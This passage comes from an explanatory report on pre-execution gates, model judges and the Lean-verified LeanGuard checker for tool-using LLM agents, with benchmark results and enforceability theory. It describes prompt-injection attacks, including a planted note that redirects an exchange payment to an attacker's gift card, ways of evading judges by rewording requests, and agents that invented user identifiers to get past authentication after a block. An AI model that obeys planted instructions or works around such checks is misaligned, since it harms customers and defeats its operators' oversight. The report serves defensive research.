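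The cancellation gate helped most when the customer lied. In one task the customer gives false information to get a cancellation, which has no effect on the gate because the gate reads the facts from the database. Agents with the gates solved this task in all 16 attempts, and agents without them solved it at most once in 16. But blocking an action does not always lead the agent to a better plan. In another task the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five trials.

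The gain also depends on the tools failing to block incorrect writes. On eight retail tasks where the tools already enforce much of the policy, the success rate was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them. The drop may be due to chance, but a bug in the gates also blocked some corrected requests that the tools would have accepted.

### The block and the message

A rejection also gives the agent information, and Reddy and colleagues did not test how much of the gain comes from the message alone. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) reports a relevant experiment, which ran the airline tasks under four conditions with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. The agent worked without help, saw which rules applied whenever it looked up or changed a record, got a warning that it could override by repeating the call, or faced a gate that refused the call.

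Success was 39% without help, 52% when the agent saw the rules, 49% with the warning and 54% with the gate. The differences among the three kinds of help are within the margin of error. Forbidden writes fell from 26 without help to 4 with the rules, 8 with the warning and 0 with the gate. The information given to the agent seems like it could account for most of the improvement in success, but only the gate ruled out forbidden writes. A company that cares mainly about task success might do nearly as well with clear messages, but it would have no guarantee against forbidden writes.

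### Agents that rarely break the rules

Zhang and colleagues also tried the gate on Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller model that rarely attempts forbidden writes. Its success rate rose from 73.0% to 75.5%, which is within the range of random variation. Most of this model's mistakes were permitted changes with the wrong details, such as the wrong flight or payment method, and a rule about who may change a booking can't catch those.

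The gain in usefulness should therefore shrink as models improve, though it may not disappear. Reddy and colleagues found that their gates raised the success rate of GPT-5.2, a much stronger OpenAI model than gpt-4o-mini, from 61.2% to 71.6%. However, they ran this test only once, and the margin of error puts the gain anywhere from 0.4 to 20.8 points. On three tasks where the gates fired, the model did worse than it had without them.

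Coded rules may help even less with business tasks outside the airline. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer-management software, includes 165 tasks with forbidden actions or protected data. Across 16 model runs, agents followed all of these rules in 91.2% of trials but succeeded in only 66.8%. Of the 876 failures, 232 involved a broken rule. Even if a gate had caught every violation and the agent had then always recovered, the success rate would have been at most about 76%.

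False blocks can still make a strong agent much less reliable. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, a set of Python guards without access to the conversation, on the airline tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of tasks completed in all four trials fell from 72% to 58%. On the 26 tasks that require a change to a booking, the number completed in all four trials fell from 13 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did worse overall. GPT 5.4 improved from 46% to 52% on the four-trial measure across all tasks, but average success on a single try fell for all three models.

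Kang and colleagues were presenting a rival system that uses a model to judge tool calls, and guards that had access to a customer's confirmation would probably do better than ToolGuard did. Still, the result shows that coded rules can make a capable agent less useful, even on a benchmark where other coded rules helped.

The information a gate receives can matter as much as its rule. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested gates that worked from a summary of the evidence. In the runs Im traced, the gates rejected valid requests because the summary left out the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity. The gates also did not significantly reduce forbidden writes.

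### What counts as success

The airline benchmark rewards caution more than most businesses would. In the version that Zhang and colleagues used, the agent should refuse and change nothing in 24 of the 50 tasks. One of the largest gains on record came from adding the gate from *NOMOS* to Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, whose success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, or 117 of 250 runs. But the agent made only 28 write calls with the gate, compared with 413 without it, so it changed nothing in at least 89 of the 117 successful runs. The gate made the agent much better at refusing, but the results don't show that customers who were entitled to a change got better service.

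A different scoring method could turn the gain into a loss. Im describes a run in which the agent makes a forbidden cancellation and the conversation ends politely. The benchmark fails the run because the database is wrong, but a model judge that reads the transcript passes it. Im's standard judge passed at least ten of the 11 forbidden writes that human reviewers confirmed. Companies usually have no correct database to compare with. A company that relied on such a judge would count these runs as successes, and a gate that blocked them might appear to lower the agent's success rate.

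*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that even τ²-bench misses some violations, because it grades each task's own criteria and not the whole policy. On the retail tasks, the *NOMOS* gate lowered raw success slightly, from 52.4% to 50.2%. But 52 of the 239 successful runs without the gate had broken a rule, compared with 11 of 229 with it, so the share of runs that succeeded without breaking a rule rose from 41.0% to 47.8%. Most of that gain depends on a strict reading of the policy, in which the customer must confirm every change separately. If one "yes" may cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the share rises only from 47.1% to 47.8%.

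### Tasks whose details are not known in advance

All these customer-service tests also start from a written policy and a fixed set of tools. The airline's policy still contains ambiguities, though. Cao found that the benchmark's next version revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks but left the policy unchanged.

Rules can reduce usefulness much more when the agent has to find out from its data whom to pay or which address to use. *NOMOS* includes a test on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, with rules that mostly limit the agent to recipients, addresses and other targets that the user has named. Without an attack, success fell by 5.0 percentage points on travel tasks, 8.3 on banking tasks, 22.5 on office workspace tasks and 76.2 on Slack tasks, where it dropped from 90.5% to 14.3%. The travel and banking losses could be due to chance, but the other two are clearly real.

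In the bank tasks, for example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appears only in the bill. A planted instruction to pay an attacker would also put the account number in a file, so a rule that allows payments only to accounts the user named blocks both. The same rules cut successful attacks in Slack from 70.5% to zero, but the agent could then do little of the work that people wanted from it. A bank could reduce the problem with a list of approved payees, but an agent whose job is to follow up on incoming messages will keep encountering names that aren't on any list.

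## What a check before execution can and cannot enforce

Some rules are impossible for any gate to enforce, however carefully it is written. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out the limits of monitors that watch a program and stop it when it is about to break a rule. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Ray extends the analysis to AI agents, whose actions are often irreversible and whose rules may depend on a judgement that can be wrong.

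A check before execution can perfectly enforce a daily limit on transfers. It can't enforce "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" without interfering with agents that would have complied. If a rule forbids emailing private data, the check can be no more accurate than the method used to decide which data is private.

### Safety properties, soundness and transparency

The theory treats a run of an agent as a history, meaning the sequence of actions that took effect. A policy P is the set of histories that the rules permit. P is a safety property if every forbidden history reaches a point after which nothing can put things right. In symbols, for every infinite history x that is not in P,

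there is an n such that x₁x₂…xₙ followed by y is not in P, for every continuation y

"No refund above $50 without a supervisor's approval" is a safety property, because once an unapproved $80 refund has gone out, no later action can undo the violation. "Safety" is a technical term here and has nothing to do with danger, so a ban on capital letters in emails is also a safety property.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) sets out two requirements for a monitor. It is sound if the actions it lets through always obey the policy, whatever the program attempts. It is transparent if it leaves a program alone whenever the program already obeys the policy. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a monitor that blocks everything never lets a violation through. Transparency protects usefulness, because a transparent monitor never blocks an agent that follows the rules.

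### Which policies a gate can enforce

Call a finite history good if it does not yet contain an irreparable violation, and write Good(P) for the set of all good histories. Ray proves that for any policy that permits at least one history, a gate can be both sound and transparent if and only if

P is a safety property, and the gate can recognise Good(P)

The second condition means that the gate has enough memory and information to tell whether the history so far, plus the proposed action, is still good. The gate then applies one test:

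after history h, allow action a if ha is in Good(P), and otherwise block it

The theorem is about deterministic gates that decide before an action takes effect, and it assumes that the facts they look up are correct.

One half of the proof shows that a gate applying this test is sound and transparent. It is sound because it keeps the history good, and transparent because a compliant agent never proposes an action that fails the test.

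For the other half, suppose P is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden infinite history whose every finite beginning could still turn into a permitted one. If an agent proposes this history one action at a time, its actions at each step, including the proposed one, could also have come from a compliant agent, so transparency requires the gate to allow the proposed action. The gate therefore allows the whole forbidden history, so it isn't sound. Ray shows that the same problem arises even if the gate decides at random or replaces actions with others.

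### When blocking is not enough

Ray's gate can always block a refund, because a refund that never happens can't break a rule about refunds. Doing nothing is less safe for machines in the physical world. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before anything has visibly gone wrong. The paper uses a shield, a gate computed in advance from a safety property and a rough model of how the environment behaves.

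The paper's example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, and to limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. A check based only on the current level might let the controller open the valve at 97 litres. The valve would then have to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres and overflow the tank. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. To find such limits, the method treats control as a game against the environment and marks every state from which the environment could force a violation.

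Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if the environment, as modelled, could then cause a violation, so the shield is as permissive as possible for that model. The guarantee holds only if the model is right. It would fail, for example, if water came in at 3 litres a second, which the model assumes can't happen. An agent that sends commands to a chemical plant probably needs such a model, but a business agent that only issues refunds does not.

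### A daily limit on transfers

Suppose transfers to any one recipient may not exceed c dollars a day. This is a safety property, because later transfers can't bring the total back down. The gate keeps a running total s for each recipient k and day w. When the agent proposes to transfer v dollars, the gate checks whether

s(k, w) + v ≤ c

If so, it allows the transfer and adds v to the total. With a limit of $500, an agent can send a landlord $300 and then $150. A further $100 would bring the total to $550, so the gate blocks it and leaves the total at $450. A transfer of $50 would still go through. The gate can also add up the refunds for each order, which closes the loophole in the shop's refund rule that let an agent pay two $40 refunds on one lamp.

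The date has to come from a trusted clock, not from the agent. Even then, a person with three accounts may get three daily limits unless the gate can link the accounts.

Rules that cover several steps matter for security. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that planted text can lead an agent through a harmful sequence of calls that each look ordinary, while most existing defences check one call or prompt at a time. But rules that use more of the history can also rely on text that an attacker can write. A total that the gate computes from completed transfers avoids this problem.

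### A payment that needs a confirmation

The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property, because no finite history can permanently violate it. The agent could still send the confirmation next, however long the customer has waited.

When the agent proposes a payment, the gate must either allow or block it before the confirmation is sent. If the gate allows the payment and the agent never sends the confirmation, the gate can't get the money back. If it blocks the payment, it may have interfered with an agent that was about to confirm.

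A more powerful monitor could hold the payment back until the agent sends the confirmation, and then release both. Ligatti and colleagues describe a market in which customers must pay for the apples they take. Their monitor holds back whichever action comes first and completes the sale only when the other one arrives. They use the term "edit automata" for monitors that can withhold and insert actions, and show that these can enforce many rules that are not safety properties.

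Holding an action works only if nobody needs its result in the meantime. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker note in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide not to have sent it. Agents often run into this problem because the model usually needs the result of one call before it chooses the next. In the payment example, the agent would also confirm a payment that had not yet gone through.

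The monitor can also add the missing action itself. Ligatti and colleagues illustrate this with San Francisco's cable cars, where a passenger may show a ticket before or after boarding. A monitor can show the ticket as soon as the passenger boards, because showing it twice does no harm. Similarly, a harness could send a standard confirmation after every payment, as long as customers don't mind an occasional duplicate.

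A company can also change the rule to a safety property, such as "No payment before the customer has agreed to it" or "After a payment, make no other call until the confirmation has gone out". The agent could still obey the second rule by paying and then stopping. Schneider discusses a similar rule for a seller who has taken a customer's money, and says that no monitor of this kind can guarantee that the seller delivers.

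Deadlines are difficult for a related reason. A monitor can enforce a limit of ten steps by stopping the program before the eleventh, but it can't enforce a limit of ten seconds because it can't stop time from passing. A gate therefore can't enforce a rule such as "Answer every complaint within 24 hours." For follow-up actions without a deadline, a company can check the agent's whole plan in advance, as Soteria does.

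### Private data in an email

"Never email private data to anyone who is not on the approved list" is a safety property, since nobody can unsend an email. Code can easily check the recipient, but to recognise Good(P), the gate must also tell whether the message contains private data. With an infallible test for that, it could enforce the rule as exactly as it enforces the transfer limit. In practice it has to rely on a model judge that gives each message a risk score, and it blocks messages that score above some threshold.

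A company could avoid the judge by adopting a stricter rule that code can check. Schneider's example is a ban on sending any message after reading a file. The gate needs to remember only whether the program has read a file. The rule stops an agent from emailing what it read, provided someone has found every way the agent can send a message. But an agent that opens a harmless price list can't email anyone for the rest of the run.

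A monitor that reliably prevents leaks will inevitably stop some harmless messages too, because it has to enforce a rule stricter than "No information flows from here to there". Schneider concludes that no monitor can enforce exactly that rule. Whether a message reveals a secret can depend on what the message would have been if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only what happened in the current run.

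### Rules that may never fire

One basic check for mistakes in a rule set is whether it can ever block anything. Suppose a rule forbids sending email after the user revokes access, but the system records revocations under a different name from the one in the rule. The rule never blocks an email, and the log looks the same as if every agent had complied. Ray proves that in a sufficiently rich rule language, no program can correctly determine for every rule set whether it can ever block anything.

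The proof shows that such rules can imitate any computer program. Suppose the rule language has two counters that can go up and down without limit, and a rule can test whether a counter is at zero. Two such counters are enough to perform any computation. Someone can write a rule set that runs one step of a chosen program each time the agent acts, and that blocks an action only when the program finishes. A method that could always determine whether a rule set ever blocks an action could also determine whether any given program ever finishes, and no general method can do that.

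A gate can still enforce such rules, because it only has to update the counters as the agent acts. Real counters have a maximum size, so someone could in principle check every possible state, but there are usually far too many.

Ray also describes a restricted language in which an automatic check is always possible. In this language, counters can only go up, and a rule can compare a counter with a fixed number but not with another counter. If the gate keeps a separate counter for each recipient, an action can read and change only the counter of the recipient it names.

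These restrictions reduce the problem to a finite number of cases. If a counter never goes down and the rules only compare it with 500, then 501 and 9,000 have the same effect. The checker therefore has to consider 502 cases, one for each value from 0 to 500 and one for all higher values. It also only has to examine one recipient, because all recipients follow the same rule and don't affect one another. The check can still be slow in the worst case.

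The language covers many ordinary business rules, such as daily limits, quotas, logging in before access, and sending nothing after access is revoked. A daily limit needs no reset, because each day gets a new counter. The language does not cover a cap on open support tickets, because that count goes down when a ticket closes, or "Total refunds may not exceed total payments", because that rule compares two running totals. A gate can enforce both rules, but a tool is not guaranteed to be able to analyse them.

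### False blocks and misses

When a gate relies on a judge, its designers have to trade misses against false blocks. Let β be the miss rate, the share of forbidden actions that get through. For a given body of information about each action, Ray defines

roc(β) = the lowest false-block rate of any decision rule that misses at most a share β of forbidden actions

The best rule for a check compares how likely the observed information would be if the action were forbidden with how likely it would be if the action were permitted, and blocks the action when the ratio is high enough. A classical result in statistics shows that no other rule using the same information blocks a smaller share of permitted actions while letting through the same share of forbidden ones.

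Ray tests the formulas on an artificial judge whose scores follow two bell curves. Permitted actions score 0 on average and forbidden ones 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. To catch 95% of forbidden actions, the gate has to block every action that scores above about 0.86, which also blocks about 20% of permitted actions.

| Miss rate | Lowest possible false-block rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5% |
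| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |

Real judges vary widely in how many permitted actions they block. On 60 labelled tool calls, Ray set thresholds to keep misses at or below 10%. A judge with 7 billion parameters blocked 3% of permitted calls, while one with 3 billion blocked 58%. On AgentDojo, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of the attacker goals at the same setting but blocked 78% of the legitimate tasks. The AgentDojo test was harder in one respect, because the judges saw only a short instruction, not who had given it.

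Better information can improve the trade-off if the judge can use it. Ray built 123 pairs of identical tool calls, with one call in each pair instructed by the user and the other by untrusted tool output. No judge could tell the two apart without being told the source of the instruction. When given the source, the 7-billion-parameter judge gave the unauthorised call a higher risk score in 116 pairs. The 3-billion-parameter judge did so in only 15 and scored the calls equally in the other 108.

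Judges can also be manipulated. Small changes to the text they saw raised the miss rate for eight of the 11 judges Ray tested this way. Those changes would not affect the transfer limit, because that gate never reads the text.

### Twenty chances to miss

A gate's misses add up over a task in the same way as a model's own errors. If the gate misses each of H forbidden attempts independently with probability β, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − (1 − β)^H, or about 64% for a miss rate of 5% and 20 attempts. Most agents don't attempt something forbidden at every step. If a share q of the steps is forbidden, again independently, the formula becomes

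1 − (1 − qβ)^H

With a tenth of the steps forbidden, the chance over 20 steps is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%.

The first formula is the right one for an attacker who keeps trying. To reduce the chance of missing at least one of 20 forbidden attempts to 5%, the gate's miss rate per attempt can be only about 0.26%. The artificial judge above would have to block about 62% of permitted actions to reach that rate.

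Independence is also an optimistic assumption in some cases, because an agent may reword a blocked request until the judge accepts it. Ray offers a guarantee that does not require independence. If the gate's miss rate is at most δ/H at each of H steps, the chance of a miss in the whole run is at most δ. A 5% limit over 20 steps therefore allows a miss rate of 0.25% per step. But the designers have to establish that rate from examples of forbidden actions similar to those the gate will check. Under Ray's method, they would need at least 399 such examples to set any threshold that doesn't block everything. The AgentDojo test had 35 forbidden items, and Ray used half of them at a time to set thresholds. That was too few even for a 5% limit on a single step, so all 23 judges in that test blocked everything.

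The arithmetic is a good reason to put as much of a rule as possible into code. If code first checks whether the recipient is on the approved list, the judge only has to examine messages to recipients who aren't on it, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake.

### The 949-case rerun

Ray also tested judges with a working agent, which ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The agent went through AgentDojo's 949 attack cases three times, first without a gate and then with each of two gates that scored every proposed tool call. The strict gate used the 3-billion-parameter judge and blocked calls that scored at least 50 out of 100. The light gate used the 7-billion-parameter judge and blocked calls that scored at least 70.

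| Setting | Cases | Successful attacks: no gate / light / strict | Task success: no gate / light / strict | Calls blocked: light / strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 144 | 12 / 10 / 0 | 38.2% / 39.6% / 37.5% | 32% / 91% |
| Slack | 105 | 25 / 11 / 3 | 21.9% / 12.4% / 16.2% | 35% / 60% |
| Travel | 140 | 8 / 9 / 1 | 10.7% / 9.3% / 6.4% | 0% / 62% |
| Office | 560 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 26.4% / 26.4% / 16.3% | 3% / 85% |
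| All | 949 | 45 / 30 / 4 | 25.4% / 24.3% / 18.0% | 12% / 78% |

The strict gate stopped nearly all the attacks, but it blocked 78% of calls and lowered task success by more than seven points. The light gate did little to reduce usefulness overall, but its effect on attacks was statistically clear only in Slack.

The agent completed about 70 fewer tasks with the strict gate. About 57 of those were in the office setting, where the gate brought no benefit because no attack succeeded even without one. A company that knew this in advance could have left the gate off there and lost only about 13 tasks. In the bank, the strict gate blocked 91% of calls but barely changed task success, so the share of blocked calls is a poor guide to how much work is lost.

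The agent completed only about a quarter of its tasks even without a gate. Current agents are much more capable, so the percentages may not apply to them.

### Why tests without the gate can't predict its cost

When a check blocks an action, the agent may ask for approval, give up or look for another way to do the same thing. In the airline tests by Reddy and colleagues, blocking a forbidden cancellation often led the agent to a correct outcome. But *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that agents on the original τ-bench invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks and found other unsafe routes after a direct violation was blocked.

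Ray looked for such effects by rerunning the 389 bank, Slack and travel cases and comparing each case with and without a gate. With the strict gate, 34 attacks failed that had succeeded without it, and five succeeded that had failed without it. With the light gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the new successes as proof that blocking sends the agent down different paths. Some of them may be random variation, though, since results also varied without any gate: attacks succeeded in 45 of these cases in the first experiment and 38 in the rerun.

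Ray's theoretical argument does not depend on those counts. Suppose an agent's first proposal is forbidden half the time, and the judge gives every proposal the same score, so the gate can't distinguish forbidden proposals from permitted ones. Suppose also that if the gate allows the first proposal, everything the agent does afterwards is harmless. If the company tolerates no violations, the gate has to block every first proposal, including the permitted half.

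Two versions of this agent could behave identically without a gate but respond differently to a block. After a block, the first always proposes a permitted action, which the gate can let through. The second version's next proposal is also forbidden half the time, so the gate has to block that as well. On average, the gate wrongly blocks 0.5 permitted actions per run of the first version and 1.0 per run of the second. No analysis of logs from ungated runs could show which version the company has or how many permitted actions the gate will wrongly block.

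A gate can block fewer permitted actions if it keeps a record of what it has blocked. In another small model, Ray allows a 5% chance of a violation and calculates how many permitted actions the best gate of each kind blocks per run. The average is 1.14 for a gate with a fixed threshold, 0.86 for one that also uses the step number, and 0.55 for one that uses its earlier decisions and scores.

The problem also applies to coded rules. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* evaluates multi-step rules offline, without a live agent. This is an easy way to find out which harmful sequences the rules would catch and which harmless ones they would stop, but it doesn't show what an agent would do next. That requires running the same tasks with the gate in place, as Ray recommends. Gemma-2-9B was Ray's reference judge in the static AgentDojo test, and none of the other 22 judges did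 significantly better. But with a live agent, it did not significantly reduce attacks at any of the three thresholds Ray tried. At the most restrictive threshold, in the bank setting, it blocked 35% of calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9, and task success dropped from 41% to 33%.

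## LeanGuard: a policy checker proved correct

Ray tested models as judges, and they often blocked legitimate calls and still let attacks through. LeanGuard, a checker that Sankar and colleagues wrote in Lean, instead uses fixed code to decide whether a call may run. The researchers proved that the code applies the written rules correctly for every call and every history. With LeanGuard, agents completed nearly as many tasks on τ²-bench as they did without it, but less than a quarter as many on DTap, which tests resistance to attacks.

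### An exchange with a planted note

Suppose a customer wants to exchange a delivered item. The agent looks up the order, and the result includes a note from an attacker. According to the note, the customer has already approved the exchange, and the agent should settle the price difference with a particular gift card, which is the attacker's. In this example from Sankar and colleagues, an unguarded agent follows the note without asking the customer.

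With LeanGuard in place, the agent proposes the same call in the same format. The harness intercepts the call, and an adapter, the software that connects LeanGuard to the shop's systems, takes a snapshot of the database. The adapter uses the snapshot to work out the facts the rules need, such as who owns the order and whether it has arrived. LeanGuard also keeps a journal of earlier events. It never treats text in a tool's output as evidence, so the planted note does not change these facts.

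LeanGuard then evaluates the rules and finds that the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange and that the gift card isn't on the customer's account. It denies the call and returns the rules that failed, with a hint to ask the customer. The customer confirms on a screen that the model doesn't control, the agent proposes the exchange again, and LeanGuard allows it.

The confirmation works only once and only for this exchange. It is tied to the exact arguments, the details the customer saw, and the state of the database at the time. If the agent changed the payment method afterwards, the customer would have to confirm again.

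LeanGuard also records each permitted call before the tool runs. If the shop's server times out and nobody knows whether the exchange went through, LeanGuard treats the exchange as used until the outcome is known. A gate that counted only completed exchanges would allow a second attempt.

### Permits, requirements and forbids

A LeanGuard policy has three kinds of rules. A permit marks an action as one the agent may take in principle, and without a permit LeanGuard denies the call. A requirement adds a condition, such as the customer's confirmation. A forbid rules an action out whatever else is true, and one of the policies that Sankar and colleagues wrote uses forbids for operations such as erasing audit logs. The full decision is

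D(c) = allow ⇔ (p(c) for some p in P) ∧ (r(c) for every r in R) ∧ (¬f(c) for every f in F) ∧ ErrorFree(c)

Here c is the proposed call together with the facts and the history, and P, R and F are the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to the call. A broad permit such as "The agent may use the shop's tools" can't override an unmet requirement.

The last term, ErrorFree, makes LeanGuard deny a call when data is missing or malformed, as with the fraud list that failed to load. Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS, instead ignores a policy that produces an error (*How We Built Cedar*, 2024). The refund would then go ahead if some other policy permitted it. Companies already use Cedar for agents. Since March 2026, an AWS gateway has been able to check each tool request against Cedar policies, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).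 The rules in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* treat any fact the system can't derive as false, so if the system failed to record that a document was untrusted, a rule against emailing secrets under the influence of untrusted text would not apply.

Denying on error is the safest of these choices, but it means every gap in the data causes a false block. In one of the experiments below, LeanGuard blocked 72 calls because the adapter handled prices incorrectly.

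Many rules also depend on what happened earlier, and LeanGuard has three operators for them:

- PREVIOUS is true if a condition held at the preceding relevant event.
- ONCE is true if a matching event occurred at some earlier point, for example if the agent has read this order's status.
- SINCE is true if one condition has held continuously since an event that met another, for example if the customer has stayed logged in since confirming.

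A rule can limit each operator to a time window, or to events that concern one customer, conversation or order, so that reading a different order doesn't count. All three operators depend only on past events, so LeanGuard can evaluate them at the moment of the call, as Ray's theorem requires.

### What the proof covers

Proving that a program evaluates rules correctly requires a definition of the rules' meaning that doesn't come from the program itself. Sankar and colleagues took theirs from the linear temporal logic library in *LeanLTL* (Vin, Miller and Fremont, 2025). Linear temporal logic is a standard language for describing how systems behave over time. Its operators, such as "next", "until" and "finally" (at some later time), refer to later times, and *LeanLTL* leaves operators for the past to future work. LeanGuard's rules refer to the past, so its proof reverses the history. With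 the newest event first, each step forward in the logic is a step into the past, so PREVIOUS becomes "next", ONCE becomes "finally" and SINCE becomes "until".

The main theorem states that, for every formula and history, the program returns true exactly when the history satisfies this definition. Further theorems extend the result to the whole admission formula, including its treatment of errors. Lean checks the proofs once, when someone builds the policy, so the agent never waits for a proof.

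Cedar's designers also used Lean to prove, for instance, that a forbid always overrides a permit. But the Cedar program that people run is written in Rust, and *Cedar* (2024) describes using the Lean version to test it. LeanGuard runs the Lean definitions that its proofs are about, so there is no second version that might differ.

Apart from the conditions that apply to any gate, the main gap in the proof is how the customer's words become a record of consent. The proof shows that LeanGuard requires an unused confirmation before it allows the exchange, but not that the customer really agreed. The experiments had no real confirmation screen. Instead, a separate model call read the conversation and recorded whether the customer had agreed, and it sometimes made mistakes, such as recording an approval without the customer's limit on the payment.

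People can also use Lean to check the policy itself. For the DTap experiment, Sankar and colleagues proved that every call their policy allows has authorisation for each of its effects. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) lets policy authors state their own properties, such as "No network access after reading a sensitive file", and prove that the policy guarantees them. This can expose a badly written rule if someone thinks of the right property to prove.

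### Five Qwen models on τ²-bench

Sankar and colleagues first translated into Lean the parts of the τ²-bench policies that a check on tool calls can enforce. This took 45 rules and 583 lines for the 43 tools in retail, airline and telecom. They then tested five of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks. Each model tried each task once without a guard, once with LeanGuard and a bare message that the call had not run, and once with LeanGuard and feedback about the failed rule, for 1,390 episodes per condition.

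Without the guard, at least 33 forbidden calls took effect, in 28 episodes. Most broke a rule about the order of steps or the current state of a record. With LeanGuard, none took effect, but as in Hong and colleagues' tests, the same rules both define a violation and block it. The figure of 33 is probably too low because it comes from replaying the finished episodes through the rules, and a replay can't establish whether the customer had consented. Across the two guarded conditions, LeanGuard stopped 338 writes that lacked the customer's confirmation.

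| Domain | Tasks | No guard | LeanGuard, bare denial | LeanGuard, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 114 | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 50 | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Telecom | 114 | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| All | 278 | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The overall drop in task success with a bare denial is statistically significant (p = 0.007), while the smaller drop with feedback is not (p = 0.21). The guard may still reduce success even with feedback. Retail success fell by almost eight points, and small gains in the other two domains partly offset that loss in the overall figure. In a separate test of the 4-billion-parameter model, with four trials per task, retail success also fell, from 86.9% to 75.0%.

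Part of the retail loss may come from a rule that allows only one modification per order, which is stricter than the benchmark's policy. The rule stopped 158 calls across the two guarded conditions. A gate also has less to prevent in retail, where Reddy and colleagues' gates didn't help either.

Conformant success, which counts only successes without a violation, is a better measure of the guard with feedback. Between 70.7% and 72.7% of unguarded episodes succeeded without a known violation, depending on how many of the 28 episodes with known violations had counted as successes. With feedback, the success rate was 70.9%. The guard with feedback therefore lowers conformant success by at most about two points, and perhaps not at all, since the replay misses violations of consent and the true unguarded figure may be lower.

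A model judge checked episodes against the whole benchmark policy and found violations in 9.7% of unguarded episodes and 6.5% of guarded episodes with feedback. The judge was the largest of the five Qwen models, so it also graded its own episodes, and some of its findings were wrong. For example, it flagged 18 activations of data roaming that LeanGuard had allowed because the customer's line was abroad. Other findings were real violations that the Lean rules didn't cover, such as handing the customer to a human too early.

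### Recovery after a denial

Feedback made agents somewhat better at correcting a denied call. They later met the missing requirement and completed the action in 9.1% of cases with feedback (48 of 526), compared with 5.5% with a bare denial (34 of 620; p = 0.02). They also repeated the same denied call less often, after 22% of denials with feedback and 30% without it.

These recovery rates are low partly because many denied calls had no acceptable version. Of the 1,613 denials based on policy, 191 were for actions the agent had already taken and 153 were for actions it was not allowed to take at all. Another 534 were for tools outside the agent's interface. Nearly all of these tools were on the customer's phone, and the agent could only ask the customer to use them.

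About three quarters of the episodes in which an agent recovered after a denial ended in success, compared with about 35% of those with a denial and no recovery. But there were too few recoveries to change the overall result much. The success rate was two percentage points higher with feedback than with a bare denial, which could be chance (p = 0.13).

The largest model did worse with feedback than with a bare denial, at 71.2% compared with 75.9%. But in 35 of the 43 tasks it solved only with the bare denial, the model with feedback never received a denial, so feedback can't have caused those failures.

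### Proved repair

Lean can also look for an acceptable version of the call itself. Suppose an account has a budget of 100 units and has already spent 60, and the agent proposes to spend 70 more. If the task allows a smaller amount, Lean can propose 40 and prove that the policy allows it. In general it looks for new arguments x′ to replace the original arguments x, such that

x′ is in C, EditOK(x, x′) holds, and D(c with x′) = allow

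C is a list of up to 32 candidate edits in order of preference, and EditOK defines which edits keep to what the user wanted. Lean returns the first candidate for which it finds a proof.

Sankar and colleagues tried this on the 252 denials caused by argument values, the only kind an edit can fix. The search found a proved repair for 88 of them, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Most of these repairs were simple. Of the 88, 64 sent a refund to the original payment method and 18 paid for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate.

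The search ran after the episodes had ended, so no agent received a repair. In 22 of the 88 cases the agent later made the repaired call on its own, and it completed 16 of those tasks. It completed only seven of the other 66. This is encouraging, but agents that find the right correction themselves were probably doing better anyway, so giving the repair to the others might help less. The proof covers only the policy, not whether a customer who wanted to spend 70 units would accept 40. That judgment depends on EditOK, which people have to write.

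### DTap and the read-only policy

τ²-bench has few attackers, so Sankar and colleagues also used a benchmark designed for attacks. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, simulate more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, in 14 domains. Their benchmark has 2,806 ordinary tasks, 1,878 direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, and 1,998 indirect attacks, in which a third party plants instructions in something the agent reads. An automated attacker refined the attacks against an agent running on GPT-5.1. In one of them, a fabricated email thread makes it look as if the user has approved the release of confidential data. A program, not a model, then checks whether the attack achieved its goal.

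Strong models are vulnerable too. Chen and colleagues found that an agent running on GPT-5.5 completed 86.3% of ordinary tasks, but 28.9% of direct attacks and 17.7% of indirect attacks on it succeeded. The agent software also made a large difference. Moving GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's own software to OpenClaw's cut the success rate of direct attacks from 58.8% to 38.6%, while the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell only from 80.5% to 78.5%.

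The LeanGuard test covered 2,611 cases in seven of the domains. Each of 199 tools has a reviewed contract that describes what a call does, such as reading a record or placing a trade. Each effect needs a grant, in which the application specifies the customer, the resource, the operation and the maximum amount. Sensitive writes also need a confirmation from the last ten minutes. In this test, however, the agents had no confirmations and had grants only to read public data and the customer's own records, so the policy was in effect read-only.

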